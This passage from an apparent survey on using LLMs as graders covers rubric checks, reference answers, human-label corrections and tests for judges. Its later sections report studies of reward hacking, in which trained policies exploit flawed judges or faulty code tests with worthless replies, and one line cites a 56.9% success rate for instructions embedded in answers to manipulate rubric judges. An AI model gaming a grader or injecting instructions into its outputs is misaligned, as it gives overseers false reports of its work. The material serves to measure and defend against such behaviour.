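A rubric of yes-or-no criteria leaves less room for disagreement than an overall grade. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 yes-or-no checks. About two thirds were on LLM-written research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens. The rest were on records of coding sessions in which an LLM edited files and used tools, and these records averaged 49,400 tokens.

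Two groups of annotators labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81). The annotators then rechecked the disputed cases against the evidence to settle the final labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding sessions |
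|---|---|---|
| Annotators, before settling disputes | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges came close to the annotators, even though the comparison favours the annotators because the final labels were based on their own. But the annotators were trained labellers, not necessarily experienced researchers or programmers. Peng and colleagues also removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check. The results show that strong judges can check well-written criteria, but they don't establish that judges can assess research.

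In most wrong verdicts, judges either treated a criterion as fully met on partial evidence, the same mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found in training, or added requirements that the criterion did not contain. In a simplified example of the first mistake, the criterion was that the assistant should not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to hand over a secret key but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the response because the assistant had not revealed the key.

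How developers run the judge also affects its accuracy. On the coding sessions, asking for four or five verdicts in one call made all six models tested less accurate, often by more than ten points. Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict helped, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes. A prompt that required explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

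Peng and colleagues stress that strong judges make different errors, but the overlap they report is much higher than chance would produce. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. If these figures are the errors two judges share as a percentage of all the errors either makes, independent judges with the same accuracy would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, because they would make few errors.

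Nagl reports a similar result in medicine. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other on 34 consensus criteria from the benchmark HealthBench. This supports the judge's verdicts on single criteria, but it doesn't show that a high total score means good advice, and the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it may not.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the remaining errors on HealthBench by comparing three LLM judges with a cheaper type of judge called a decision model. Where the decision model was wrong, 55.8% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the paper's test sets, the median of the three LLM judges never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. This comparison slightly favors the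 single judge, because nobody can know in advance which judge will be the most accurate.

Panels did better in law. Al Zubaer and colleagues found that in public law, the median grade of three large open models reached a weighted kappa of 0.88 with the instructor, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three. Part of the difference between this result and the earlier one may come from the measure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* counted only exact matches in at least some of its tests, whereas weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, and a median of noisy grades is often close to the right grade.

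### Interpretation and overall quality

In qualitative research, experts work out what a speaker meant. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the interpretations. Three raters from a trained pool of four scored each of 60 interpretations, 12 from each model, for accuracy, nuance and coherence. Reliability was about 0.5 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

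The judge's average scores for the five models had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the raters' averages. With only five models, this is not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Han and colleagues suggest using the judge to eliminate weak models, since it ranked the same two models at the bottom as the raters did. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two 10% of the time. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also easy to identify as weak because it often stopped mid-sentence.

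In one excerpt, an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model interpreted this as astonishment. The raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly expressed astonishment. In another, a model restated the topic of a vague remark without interpreting it, and the judge gave it 5 while the raters gave it 2.22. Han and colleagues picked these cases for their large disagreements, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. But a policy trained on that judge's faithfulness scores could learn to paraphrase instead of interpreting.

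The judge's coherence score had the strongest correlation with the raters' overall scores across models, at 0.67. But it was almost useless as a measure of single interpretations, because 59 of the 60 got full marks. In a GRPO group, scores like these would nearly always tie.

Experts can find it easier to recognise overall quality than to score its parts. Nagl describes JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Their verdicts correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they scored answers at the same levels with a rubric. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better when comparing pairs (0.38) than when using the rubric (0.20), but it was still far from reliable. The result may exaggerate the advantage of comparing pairs, because the researchers produced the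 levels by prompting a model, which made the better answers better in every respect. A rubric should help more with real answers, which often do well on one issue and badly on another.

Judges also fell well short of people on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the best LLM judge gave exactly the right score 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for human raters. Even a rule that always picked a correct judge when there was one would have done worse than the raters. ELLIPSE was the only test set with a human baseline where this happened, so judges seem to have particular trouble with this kind of scoring.

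### Reference answers

These studies differ in subject, judge and measure, so comparing them can't show why some judges agree with experts more than others do. Comparisons within a single study that change only one thing are more informative.

A reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.645 for an unaided judge on 500 test pairs, 0.852 when the judge was given relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 when it was given the reference answer instead. The reference answer helped partly because the correct answers in the test repeated it, so the judge only had to match them.

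Without a reference, judges tend to be too lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested this in three languages by changing whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Gemini Flash-Lite showed the same pattern on the vision exam. It marked students 1.78 points too low on average with the reference solution and 3.30 points too high without it, and removing the reference raised its average error by about 0.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, removing the reference instead cut the error by 3.12 points on the vision exam, where the model had been much too harsh, but made almost no difference on the machine-learning exam.

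Reference answers help a judge less when a question has several good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked the yes-or-no verdicts of a judge that had only reference answers to go by. Among 624 answers, the judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

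The same paper reports scores for 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators considered factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Because all 26 cases involved faulty labels, they show how much harm an incomplete reference can do, but not how often it happens.

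The same problem appears in law, where Nagl and colleagues found that the judge and reviewers disagreed mostly about presentation and about conclusions reached by a different route from the reference solution's. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference does harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs, but its evidence of harm is weak. On 310 summaries, a judge given a reference summary flagged more of the correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and 0.133).

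A bias against answers that differ from the reference matters more in training than general harshness, which GRPO cancels out. The bias would push the policy towards the reference's approach, even when another is just as good.

A judge may also fail to use the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and adjusted the answers under review to match. Scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned in training. Discounting a false reference is not always a fault, but the same tendency would also keep a correct reference from fixing the judge's mistakes.

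### Task-specific rubrics

Al Zubaer and colleagues gave each model the same scripts with four versions of the prompt. These are the weighted kappas with the instructor for four of the models in public law:

| Judge | Neither | Sample solution | Rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
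| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

For most models, the rubric helped more than the sample solution, and the two together helped most. In criminal law, for example, GPT-5 rose from 0.31 with neither to 0.39 with the solution, 0.56 with the rubric and 0.60 with both. A rubric describes an excellent answer, as a sample solution does, but also specifies how many points a mediocre one deserves.

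GPT-5.1 got worse with every addition in both subjects. The study doesn't explain why, but the result means a developer can't assume that more guidance will help a new version of a judge. With 16 scripts, small differences in the table could be due to chance, though Mistral's rise from 0.11 to 0.79 is far too large for that.

A separate study of four American law-school finals supports the general result. Nagl reports that GPT-5's scores for 205 student scripts correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the exam, when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. Scoring each element of the rubric separately did not help, and neither did comparing scripts in pairs.

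In that study and in public law, the same person wrote the rubric and gave the grades that served as the standard. The judge may therefore be applying one examiner's preferences as much as a general measure of legal quality. That is fine for marking the examiner's own class, but a policy trained on the rubric would learn those preferences too.

Rubrics also help human graders agree with each other. On the public-law scripts, the spread of grades was 2.94 points among human graders with a rubric and 5.25 among those without. A rubric can therefore raise both the judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other, which is the standard for evaluating the judge. A study that reports only the judge's improvement may overstate how much the gap between the two has narrowed.

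Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. Each task in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark that Nagl reviews, took about three hours of expert time, including the rubric. At that rate, 1,000 training prompts would take 3,000 hours. Rubrics written by models take less expert time, but in the studies Nagl cites they are worse than experts' rubrics. A judge with a rubric can also still be manipulated. When researchers embedded instructions to the judge in the answers, an average of 56.9% of the attacks on rubric-based judges succeeded.

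### Judges that can do the task themselves

*No Free Labels* (2025) compared LLM judges with finance experts. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. *JudgeBench* showed a similar link between answering and judging on questions with a checkable answer. Someone has to provide a reference answer for questions the judge can't answer.

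Reasoning before grading seems to help. In Al Zubaer and colleagues' public-law test, with both a rubric and a solution provided, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary version. In criminal law, the figures were 0.45 and 0.10. On the vision exam, letting Gemini Flash-Lite reason first closed about three quarters of its gap to the best judge. These comparisons don't measure whether the judge could have written a good answer itself, so they support *No Free Labels* only indirectly.

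Testing a model is a better way to judge its competence than looking at its size. On the vision exam, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B had an average error of 3.51 points, less than half the 32B version's 7.49.

### Answers written by models

In training, a judge scores only answers written by the policy, but researchers often validate judges on students' work. Nagl and colleagues compared a judge's performance on solutions written by people and by LLMs. Their main judge's correlation with the reviewers was 0.76 on the human solutions and 0.64 on the LLM solutions. On whether the legal result was correct, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The judge also passed a test of whether it could replace a reviewer on the human solutions, but failed it on the LLM solutions.

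A plausible explanation is that LLMs write fluently even when they get the law wrong, so the judge can't use clumsy writing as a sign of weak reasoning. But with only 15 LLM-written solutions, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation would also be lower if the LLMs' solutions varied less in quality. All six judges did worse on these solutions in the replacement test, but they graded the same 15, so their results aren't independent.

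The table sets out how far the evidence supports each condition for agreement with experts.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer, when only one answer is right | Balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.919 in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* | Fairly strong, though part of the gain is simple matching |
| A reference answer, when several answers are acceptable | 66 wrong rejections against 5 wrong acceptances in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* | Moderate for unfair rejections, weak for overall harm |
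| A rubric written for the task | Large gains for most judges tested by Al Zubaer and colleagues, and on four American law exams | Moderate, with few scripts and one clear exception |
| Grading instructions that don't conflict with the rubric | A strict prompt ruined 14 of 17 open-weights judges tested by Habibullah and colleagues | Strong for open-weights models on the vision exam, mixed on the second exam |
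| A judge that can answer the question itself | Agreement with experts only on such questions in *No Free Labels* | Moderate, and weaker for long essays |
| Criteria that a reader can check in the text | Near-human accuracy for Peng and colleagues, poor results on interpretation for Han and colleagues | Suggestive, because the studies also differ in judge and measure |
| Answers by people instead of models | Correlations of 0.76 and 0.64 for Nagl and colleagues | Weak, with 15 model-written answers |

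## How to test a grader before relying on it

A developer might use a grader to estimate the average quality of a policy's outputs, to decide whether a single output is acceptable, or to supply the reward in training. The estimated average can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, if the developer knows how far the errors shift it. Deciding on a single output requires some evidence of whether that particular verdict is right. A grader that supplies the reward has to stay accurate on outputs that no test set contains, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the grader overrates.

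### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Suppose an LLM judge accepts 72% of 10,000 answers from a policy. The sampling error is under half a percentage point, but the judge may be too lenient. To find out, people label a random sample of 200 further answers, which the judge also grades:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 110 | 10 |
| People reject | 30 | 50 |

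People accept 60% of these answers and the judge accepts 70%, so the judge is ten points too lenient. Subtracting this from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 62%. The method is called prediction-powered inference. If s is the human score (1 or 0) and s̃ the judge's, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where N answers have only the judge's score and n have both.

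Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts to the 200 human labels reduces the standard error only from 3.5 points to 3.1, because the size of the correction is still uncertain. A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the estimate from human labels alone is more precise. With the best weights, it gives 61% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 300 human labels.

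The correction works only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, so each new version of a policy needs fresh labels. In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, acceptance rose from 72% to 94% during training while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Subtracting the 52-point bias measured before training would have given an estimated final accuracy of 42%, about twice the true figure.

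*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad answers into the estimate. These are 92% and 38% in the example above. In the simplest version, an overall acceptance rate of 72% then implies that about 63% of the answers are good. This works even if the share of good answers changes, but it also fails if training raises the rate at which the judge accepts bad ones.

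### Why the saving is at most about half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, such corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the judge adds. With unlimited verdicts, n human labels are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores, and for such a judge ρ² cannot exceed one half.

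Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge errs only by rejecting right answers, so ρ² is 0.44 and 1,000 human labels are worth 1,800. If the judge instead makes half of its errors by accepting wrong answers, 1,000 labels are worth only about 1,250.

The proof assumes that each output is either good or bad, that the labelled outputs are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. A developer could save more labels by assuming something about the judge's errors, but the estimate would then depend on that assumption. On two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge saved more than half the labels only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

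They also showed that a judge can agree with people often and still have a large bias. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of outputs can overstate or understate a model's score by 15 points. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

A judge's mistakes can reverse the ranking of two models. If a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, model A might get the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B the same 80 and 15 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 85. When Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly, graded ten leading models this way, their order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

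### Replacing a human rater

Studies often report a judge's agreement with people without saying how much would be enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items, and the researcher then takes these steps:

1. Leave one person out. For each item, measure how closely the judge's label matches those of the remaining people, and how closely the left-out person's label does.
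2. Find the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the left-out person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Reduce the person's share by an allowance for the higher cost of human labels, and use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for each person, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
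5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three lawyers and the judge each mark 100 answers as acceptable or not. One lawyer is left out, and that lawyer and the judge are each compared with the other two. The judge matches those two better on 15 answers, the left-out lawyer matches them better on 12, and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well as the lawyer on 88% of answers, and the lawyer does at least as well as the judge on 85%. That lead could easily be chance (p = 0.28). If the test allows the judge's share to be up to 15 points below the lawyer's, a margin chosen here for illustration, the judge clearly wins (p = 0.0004). The comparison is repeated with each lawyer left out, and the judge passes if it wins at least two of the three.

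Because of the allowance, a judge can also pass when it is slightly worse than the people it would replace. If every lawyer did better than the judge on 15 answers and worse on 10, the judge would still pass with the same allowance. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but not necessarily for the task.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Trying several combinations gives a judge more chances to pass by luck, so a developer should test the chosen combination again on new items. Those items should also resemble the ones the judge will grade. The law-exam judge tested by Nagl and colleagues could replace a reviewer on solutions written by people, but not on those written by LLMs.

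### Deciding whether to trust a single verdict

Even a judge that is right 90% of the time gives no indication of which verdicts are wrong. Disagreement within a panel of judges is the usual warning sign, but judges with similar training can all make the same mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) develops a risk score for a panel's choice between two answers. The score also uses signs besides disagreement and needs no human labels.

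Each judge gives a probability that answer A is better. The team fits a statistical model that separates the panel's shared preference on an item from each judge's general leaning and from the effects of changes to the prompt. The model can then predict a judge's probability for an item from the other judges' responses. Three measures feed into the score:

- **Uncertainty** is high when the average predicted probability is close to one half.
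- **Mismatch** is high when the judges' own probabilities differ from the predictions, or are uncertain themselves.
- **Sensitivity** is high when swapping the order of the answers or changing the rubric shifts the probabilities.

The method converts each measure to a percentile between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other unlabelled items, and combines the three as

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1 - z_U)(1 - z_C)(1 - z_S)\big]^{1/3}$$

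where z_U, z_C and z_S are the percentiles for uncertainty, mismatch and sensitivity. In one case, the panel chose the wrong answer by a vote of 60%. The percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.79. In another, every judge chose the wrong answer, but the risk was 0.97 because the probabilities were unusually sensitive to changes in the prompt.

The table shows how often the panel's majority verdict was wrong on all test items and on the half with the lowest risk. The last column uses whichever of four simpler uncertainty scores worked best on each benchmark.

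| Benchmark | Judges | All items | Lowest-risk half | Lowest-risk half, best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from setting aside uncertain cases, since the simpler scores do nearly as well as the new one. The new score has a clearer advantage when at least 80% of the judges agree. In those cases, it was the best on average at separating wrong verdicts from right ones on all five benchmarks, though the figures for the last two are rough because they had only 83 and 40 test items.

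The score ranks cases by risk but does not estimate the chance of an error, so a developer would need some human labels to learn the error rate below any given cut-off. On Chatbot Arena, nearly a fifth of the "safest" verdicts disagreed with human preference. Ba and colleagues warn that a verdict with a low score can be wrong, particularly when the judges share a bias.

### Checking whether small changes alter the score

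*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rewrites graded outputs and checks whether a judge responds as it should. Some tests change only the spacing and indentation, paraphrase the text, make it longer or shorter, or resubmit it unchanged, and the score should stay the same. Another test rewrites an output so that it breaks the rubric, and the verdict should change. This test is essential because a judge that gave every output the same score would pass all the others.

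The team, from the research organisation RAND, tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Three of the benchmarks included layout tests, and on two of those benchmarks, judges did worst on average when only the layout changed. Judges also did worse on school essays scored from 1 to 6 than on yes-or-no questions about harmful content. On records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 inserted violations, while each of the other three caught 14.

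These tests are too small to rank the judges. Most used ten items, and the lowest result for paraphrased essays, 4 out of 10, is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. The harness also compares each verdict with an expected score, so a judge that consistently disagrees with that score fails even if the rewriting doesn't change its verdicts. Developers can measure stability alone by comparing the judge's scores before and after the change. The software is more useful than these first results because anyone can run it on their own judge with more items.

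### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

None of these tests shows what will happen when a policy trains on the judge's scores. A developer can check how often the judge accepts known kinds of worthless reply, but a policy can learn such a reply only if it sometimes writes one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measure two things before training: the share p of the policy's outputs that are of a given kind, and the share f of such replies that the judge accepts. Their product gives the exposure,

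$$\text{exposure} = N p f$$

which is the number of worthless replies of that kind that the judge is expected to reward in one update with N outputs. They predict that the policy will first exploit the kind with the highest exposure.

The table shows two runs with the same judge and 256 outputs per update. Before each run, the team fine-tuned the policy to occasionally write two kinds of worthless reply.

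| Run | Kind of reply | Share of outputs | Judge accepts | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | exploited from update 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | not exploited |
| 2 | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | exploited from update 60 |
| 2 | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | not exploited |

A prediction based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been wrong for run 1, and one based only on the policy's tendencies would have been wrong for run 2.

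The main experiment trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, which checked its answers to mathematics problems against reference answers. The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the kind of reply it exploited first had the highest exposure. That kind had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent kind in only 2. The team then recorded predictions before ten further runs and got nine right.

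All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved about 17% of the time before training. GRPO gives rare rewards larger advantages, so a worthless reply that the grader accepted influenced training about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Blocking the most exposed kind of reply gave little protection. In two of the ten further runs, a rule rejected the kind of reply that the policy had exploited in an earlier run with the same judge. Both times the policy exploited another kind instead, only 10 updates later than before in one run and 20 in the other. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once developers close the loophole, how many independent runs there were, and what rule defined an exploit.

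The predictions are impressive but come from an artificial setting. The untrained policy wrote any of the 14 kinds of reply in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so Lyu and colleagues added such replies to its fine-tuning data. They made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 4% in six of the later runs. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of the policy. Exposure covers only flaws that the developer already knows to look for, and a larger policy might find others. It also does not predict which kind of reply may take over later in a run.

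Two of the judges show why good results on ordinary outputs do not make a judge safe to use as a reward. R1-Distill-Verifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. That makes it the sensible choice for estimating the policy's average accuracy or checking individual answers. But on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs, and exploited the less accurate judge in only one of three. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted one kind of worthless reply on 63% of problems, while the less accurate judge did so on 13%. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the untrained policy would probably contain no such reply, so the flaw would not affect the measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues' judges showed a similar mismatch between agreement on fixed answers and the results of training.

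### Looking for warnings early in training

In a 2026 project on leading indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI tried to detect exploits while they were still too rare to observe directly. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on programs that pass faulty tests without solving the task, and saved copies of the model during training. They then started each copy's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit. To estimate how often the model would cheat unprompted, they weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write those opening words itself, relative to the source they came from. If an opening leads to an exploit 20% of the time, but the model is one ten-thousandth as likely as the source to write it, that opening contributes 0.002% to the estimate.

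Early in training, these estimates were about 300 to 100,000 times too low. Most of the early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating, so openings about cheating missed them. A low estimate therefore can't show that a training run is safe.

The trend in the estimate was more informative. In 16 cases, the team predicted whether a type of exploit would eventually exceed 10% of outputs, and in six of them it did. In 90% of comparisons between an exploit that emerged and one that did not, the estimate from the earliest copies rose faster for the one that emerged. With a slightly later cut-off, this was true of every comparison. But eight of the ten cases without an exploit came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the task was mostly to distinguish those models from ones that had. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is much easier than predicting the course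 of a real training run. The experiment also used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, and automatic code tests rather than an LLM judge.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports another warning sign, a score from probing the policy on a fixed set of outputs that pass a flawed reward but fail the true one. Saved versions of the policy that had a high score but were hacking in fewer than 5% of outputs later reached an average hacking rate of 37%. Versions that had a low score but were already hacking in 15% to 30% of outputs later averaged 25%. A developer who checked only the current hacking rate would have missed the versions that went on to hack more.
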